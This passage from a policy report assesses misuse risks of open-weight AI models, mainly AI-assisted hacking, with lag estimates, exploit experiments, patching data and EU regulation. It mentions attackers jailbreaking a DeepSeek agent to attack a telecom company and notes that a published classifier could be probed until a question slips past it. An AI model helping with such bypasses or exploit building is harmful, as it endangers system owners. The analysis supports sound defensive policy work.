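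NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list so that people without access to the underlying secrets could use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations. To protect government secrets and users' privacy, the company tested the classifier on invented prompts, and NNSA checked the results.

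The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The prompts it missed were 5.2% of the concerning ones and 3.8% of the total, so about 73% of all the prompts were concerning. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 or 90 were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%.

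When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it raised false alarms about some conversations on news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, which run open-weight models for customers, belong to the forum and so have a way to get it. No host appears to have said publicly that it uses the classifier on open models. Smaller hosts and those outside the United States may have no access to it.

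NNSA could offer the classifier to any American host that verifies its customers. Publishing it would be riskier, because an attacker could test questions on a private copy until one got past it.

### What rules for AI add

Rules for AI add little to controls on nuclear materials, because terrorist groups have no uranium and states that want a bomb have their own scientists. In the grid that NTIA used to illustrate its thresholds, a weapon that requires heavily regulated materials and a builder with a doctorate falls in a cell marked "do nothing". Testing models is still worthwhile because they might save a state's engineers some time. NNSA can test an open model after release without the developer's help, but to test it earlier, it needs the developer to provide the weights. Developers should disclose test results only in general terms, since American law keeps much information about nuclear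 weapon design secret no matter who produces it.

Rules for AI add even less protection against radiological devices. Money spent on checking a model's answers about dirty bombs would do more good if spent on checking buyers' licences and replacing the strongest radioactive sources.

Rules for AI could help most against chemical weapons, because so many precursors have ordinary uses that controls on them will always have gaps. A developer that tested for chemistry as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology would learn whether it needed to filter its training data. The American review scheme does not encourage such testing, because its benchmark measures only hacking. Hosts could run a chemical filter alongside the nuclear one, but it would raise more false alarms because chemists routinely ask borderline questions. Disclosure would mainly help the authorities who decide which precursors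 to control.

The limited scale of a chemical attack also strengthens the case for leaving weights unrestricted while governments improve other controls. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway was a disaster for the city, but the harm was confined to places the sarin reached. A government therefore doesn't need to prepare for the worst case as it would with a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

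However, trying other measures first makes sense only if a country has them, and the United States has fewer for chemicals than it did in 2023. Renewing the lapsed programme would help most against theft and insiders, but it would do little about someone who buys small amounts from ordinary shops. The European rules are a better example to follow for those purchases. An attacker using an open model on a laptop would still have to buy the ingredients, and American shopkeepers have no general federal duty to report suspicious purchases.

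## Cyber misuse

A hacker's model, tools and target are all software, so suppliers can't screen orders or report odd purchases as they can for uranium, precursor chemicals or synthetic DNA. A hacker can also try again minutes after failing, whereas a biologist may lose weeks to a failed experiment. The main remaining control outside the model is to make targets harder to break into, and that work falls to millions of separate owners, many of whom have no security staff.

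Removing hacking tools from the internet is a poor substitute for controlling materials. GitHub took down ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, but researchers later found 8,427 of its control consoles exposed online, about 90% of which had first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The researchers counted internet addresses, so one user could account for several, and some users may have been testing their own systems.

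In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people.

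### How far open models trail in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the method. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

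The upper end of the range comes from the 32-step simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it tested the models on few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) based this estimate on an index that combines several hacking benchmarks. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some models' scores come from only a few tests.

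The two estimates are closer than they look. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI appears to count back from mid-October, about seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Epoch AI's scores give a lag of about five months if it is measured from the release of the weights instead. AISI's method is more useful to defenders, who want to know how long they have after a closed model comes out.

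Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. The newest result, from December 2026, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot's model with a restricted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Internal tests | 6–10 months |
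| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months, from Mythos 5 in June to Kimi's weights in November |

Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the browser benchmark in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can if the lag is four months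 (2^(4/4.7)), and 2.8 times as long if it is seven.

The lag between open-weight and closed models can disappear in a single skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed both at building exploits (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

Open models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a weaker but cheaper model can afford many more attempts.

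### What closed models can do now

If the lag holds, open models in the first half of 2027 will be able to do roughly what closed models can do today. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser over two weeks in early 2026, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. By June an open model matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was much better at turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic gave it recent security fixes and asked it to work out how to attack computers that had not installed them. It built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox fixes and eight of 21 fixes for the core of Windows.

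An open-weight model can now build working browser attacks without human help. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious page, which is serious but less so than the full control that Mythos Preview achieved. The team could not repeat the result on Chrome, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, thought a stronger model or better prompting might succeed.

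Kimi K3.1 Pro has since gone further on simulated networks. It completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per success, while Mythos 5 succeeded in two of ten (Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi refused none of the tasks. The American government had ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreigners from Mythos. About five months later, anyone could download a model that performed as well on these tests.

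Neither model could finish AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have. As in the earlier tests, nobody was defending the simulated networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects abilities like the Astra models' to reach open models in 2027.

### Recorded attacks

Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, but in one early case they could identify it from the malware itself. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that targeted government bodies and sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group.

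A longer attack came to light in November 2026. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Malbear Labs found an AI agent running on DeepSeek had spent two weeks attacking a European telecoms company. The attackers had got past the model's refusals, but this does not show whether they ran their own copy. If they used a hosted service, its operator had two weeks to notice the attack.

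Security researchers believe that Chinese hackers, some of them linked to the state, more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek. That figure comes from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), which also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT, so open-weight models may not account for the whole increase.

Other recent campaigns show how large AI-assisted attacks have become, but not whether open models made them possible. Taiwan's government confirmed in August that an AI-driven campaign had targeted it in July (Al-Monitor, 2026). In an AI-powered campaign in December, an attacker stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and SoftBank (Cimpanu, 2026).

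Criminals are interested in open models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that in early 2025 sellers on darknet forums were already advertising specialised attack models for private computers. A security consultant told Axios that after GLM-5.2 came out, users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get it to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

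In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that ran OpenAI's smaller open model on the victim's computer. The ransomware turned out to be a harmless prototype built by researchers at New York University.

Many attackers still use closed services. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, studied prompt logs that Cisco's security team collected from attackers' machines, which ran applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Companies that run closed models publish much of what outsiders know about misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. No company has comparable records for private copies of an open model, so public reports probably undercount attackers' use of them.

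### How many systems are still exposed?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. A closed model can find a flaw months before an open one can, and in those months the software's maker has to write a fix and owners have to install it.

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how long it takes to install fixes for flaws that attackers are known to be using. It found that 85% of these flaws were still unfixed 30 days after a fix became available, 47% after 60 days, and 8% after a year.

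Suppose someone uses a closed model to find a software flaw today and tells only the software's maker. An open model can find the same flaw after either 120 or 210 days. If the maker takes 90 days to issue a fix, owners have 30 days to install it in the first case and 120 in the second. The table shows the estimated share of systems still exposed when the open model catches up. For periods between 60 days and a year, the estimates are based on the unfixed share falling by the same percentage each day.

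| What happens | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Maker issues a fix after 90 days | 85% | 33% |
| Maker issues a fix after 30 days | 39% | 23% |
| Fix after 90 days, but owners install it twice as fast | 47% | 17% |
| Maker no longer supports the product | 100% | 100% |

Releasing the fix two months sooner helps more than doubling the speed of installation if the lag is four months, but less if the lag is seven months.

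These figures are rough. Browsers and phones usually update themselves within days, which is much faster. Owners probably take longer to patch ordinary flaws than the ones in Verizon's data, which attackers were already exploiting.

The bigger problem is that the lag protects people only while the flaw is secret. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and the Firefox experiment shows that an open model can sometimes turn that information into a working attack. Once a fix is out, attackers don't need to wait for an open model that can find flaws by itself. Google's Mandiant found that the average time between a fix and the first known attack had already fallen from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. On Verizon's figures, most systems would still be exposed five days after a fix.

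### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to use the lag. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work only, and grew to about 200 members, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May 2026 they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years (SecureWorld's *Alert*).

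Mozilla shows what a well-staffed participant can do with this access. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Few software makers have a security staff like Mozilla's, and many widely used programs depend on one or two volunteers who could not handle a hundred reports in a month.

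Developers of open models can offer early access too, but for a shorter time. Z.ai gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their best hacking models and keep the requirement in place. Two weeks may be enough to find flaws and start fixing them. But even if every fix had been ready on the first day, Verizon's figures suggest that owners would have installed fewer than 15% of them before the weights came out.

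Under coordinated disclosure, which finders and makers usually follow, the finder reports a flaw privately and keeps it secret until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, gives makers 90 days. The worked example suggests that this is now too long for serious flaws in well-funded products. But a shorter deadline would be hard on volunteer makers, and a deadline that passes without a fix exposes the product's users. Makers could also ship each fix on the day they publish its code, which would close the gap that the Firefox experiment exploited.

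jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly and that getting the fixes onto people's computers is the hard part. The EU has the most ambitious law on this subject.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network, from routers to accounting programs. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

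The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, fix new ones without delay, and supply free security updates for at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Consumer products should install updates automatically by default. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

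Automatic updates could help more than any other part of the Act, because they avoid the delay of waiting for each owner to act. But the Act's duties take effect late. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, they will surpass the best closed models of December 2026 well before the Act fully applies.

The update duties mostly don't apply to products already on the market by December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The Act also exempts people who write open-source software without a commercial purpose. This is fair to volunteers, but it leaves flaws in code that many companies depend on. Companies that build such code into their products must report flaws to the people who maintain it and share any fix they write.

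### Small operators and old equipment

A town's water company may run control systems that it can't switch off to install an update, and it may not know which software they contain. The American and British cybersecurity agencies offer free services that warn organisations about weaknesses in their systems. These warnings help only if someone has time to act on them, so small operators may need grants or a shared security team more than another alert.

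Basic precautions still stop many attacks. In February 2026 Amazon described an attacker with limited skills who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on when a target had better protection. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have blocked many of the break-ins without any software fix.

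When a maker stops issuing fixes for its equipment, owners can only replace it or disconnect it from the internet. In February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported devices from the edges of their networks, but private owners are under no such order. A government that wants hospitals to replace old scanners and routers will probably have to pay for some of the replacements.

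### Do open models favour defenders?

The July 2026 open letter claims that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This claim is strongest in computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and write the fix in the same afternoon. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Companies can also run an open model privately on confidential code.

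Open models also give defenders wider access, which nobody can take away. Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations out of millions, and the June order against foreign use of Anthropic's models showed defenders in Europe and Asia that they could lose an American closed model overnight.

However, the most impressive defensive results so far, at Mozilla and elsewhere in Project Glasswing, came from a closed model that defenders received first. An open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Attackers can use the model at once, while defenders still have to distribute fixes and wait for owners to install them. SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, similarly argues in The Next Web's article that attackers adapt faster than hospitals do.

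Events since GLM-5.3's release partly support each side. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert considered GLM-5.3 just as capable as Mythos by then, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. Lambert expected "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". However, GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so its release was not quite a full test of Lambert's argument.

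A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry call "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and conceded that "fine" understated the expense and hard work ahead. The rush is ambiguous evidence, because defenders can fix a flaw once someone discloses it. But emergency response teams were overstretched, and by December the US cybersecurity agency was investigating AI-assisted break-ins at federal agencies, according to Cimpanu.

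In September, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, offered a simpler explanation for the early calm: most criminals don't need new flaws because they still make money from years-old ones that owners never fixed. Sanabria had seen no rise in attacks using unknown flaws. If the explanation is right, criminals may change their methods only when the old ones stop making money, so calm in the first weeks after a release is weak evidence about who benefits in the end.

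The letter's claim is probably true for companies that write their own software, employ security staff and can update every user automatically. Each fix removes a flaw permanently, and checking new code with a model before release should leave fewer flaws for attackers to find. The claim is probably false for the owners of old or neglected systems, who face more capable attackers and can't use the new tool. Since attackers can choose the weakest targets, these owners will suffer most of the harm for some years.

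### Criminals and states

Monitoring by hosts is useful against criminals even though they can download free weights and run models themselves. Cisco's logs show that many attackers use cloud services although open models are available, and the Russian malware of 2025 depended on a host. A host could cut off such malware on every victim's machine at once by closing one account. Hosts would still need verified accounts to tell criminals from professional security testers.

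The effect will shrink as capable models get smaller. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, so at four bits each its weights take up 160 gigabytes, which fills two H100 chips. A gang could rent three H100s for about $9 an hour, and no host would see the gang's requests.

Deployers have some influence because the coding assistants they run can write an attack as readily as an ordinary program. Requiring deployers to keep filters on and retain logs would help catch careless criminals, but requiring organisations to fix security flaws in their own systems would do more to reduce the risk. American federal agencies already have deadlines, usually two or three weeks, for fixing flaws that attackers are known to use. Extending such deadlines to hospitals and power companies would be reasonable if the government helped the smallest ones pay.

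Disclosure is more useful for cyber misuse than for biological or chemical weapons, because defenders can act on it within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's hacking scores along with the delay to the model's release, which gave every security team two weeks' notice. Criminals read the same announcement, but they would have tried the model anyway.

Testing before release has the same benefit if it happens early enough. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December, about five weeks after the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. If AISI had received the model when Moonshot began selling access in October, it could have warned defenders before attackers had the model. The American review scheme measures the relevant skill but exempts open models.

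The duties on hosts, deployers and developers would do little against a capable state. Its hackers can run any open model on their own chips, train a specialised version, or steal a closed model. They may also keep secret the software flaws that only they have found. Improving targets' defences is the only measure here that works against governments as well as criminals, because fixing a flaw stops anyone from using it. A patient intelligence service would still get in, but its hackers would have to use their secret flaws on systems they can now enter through known ones.
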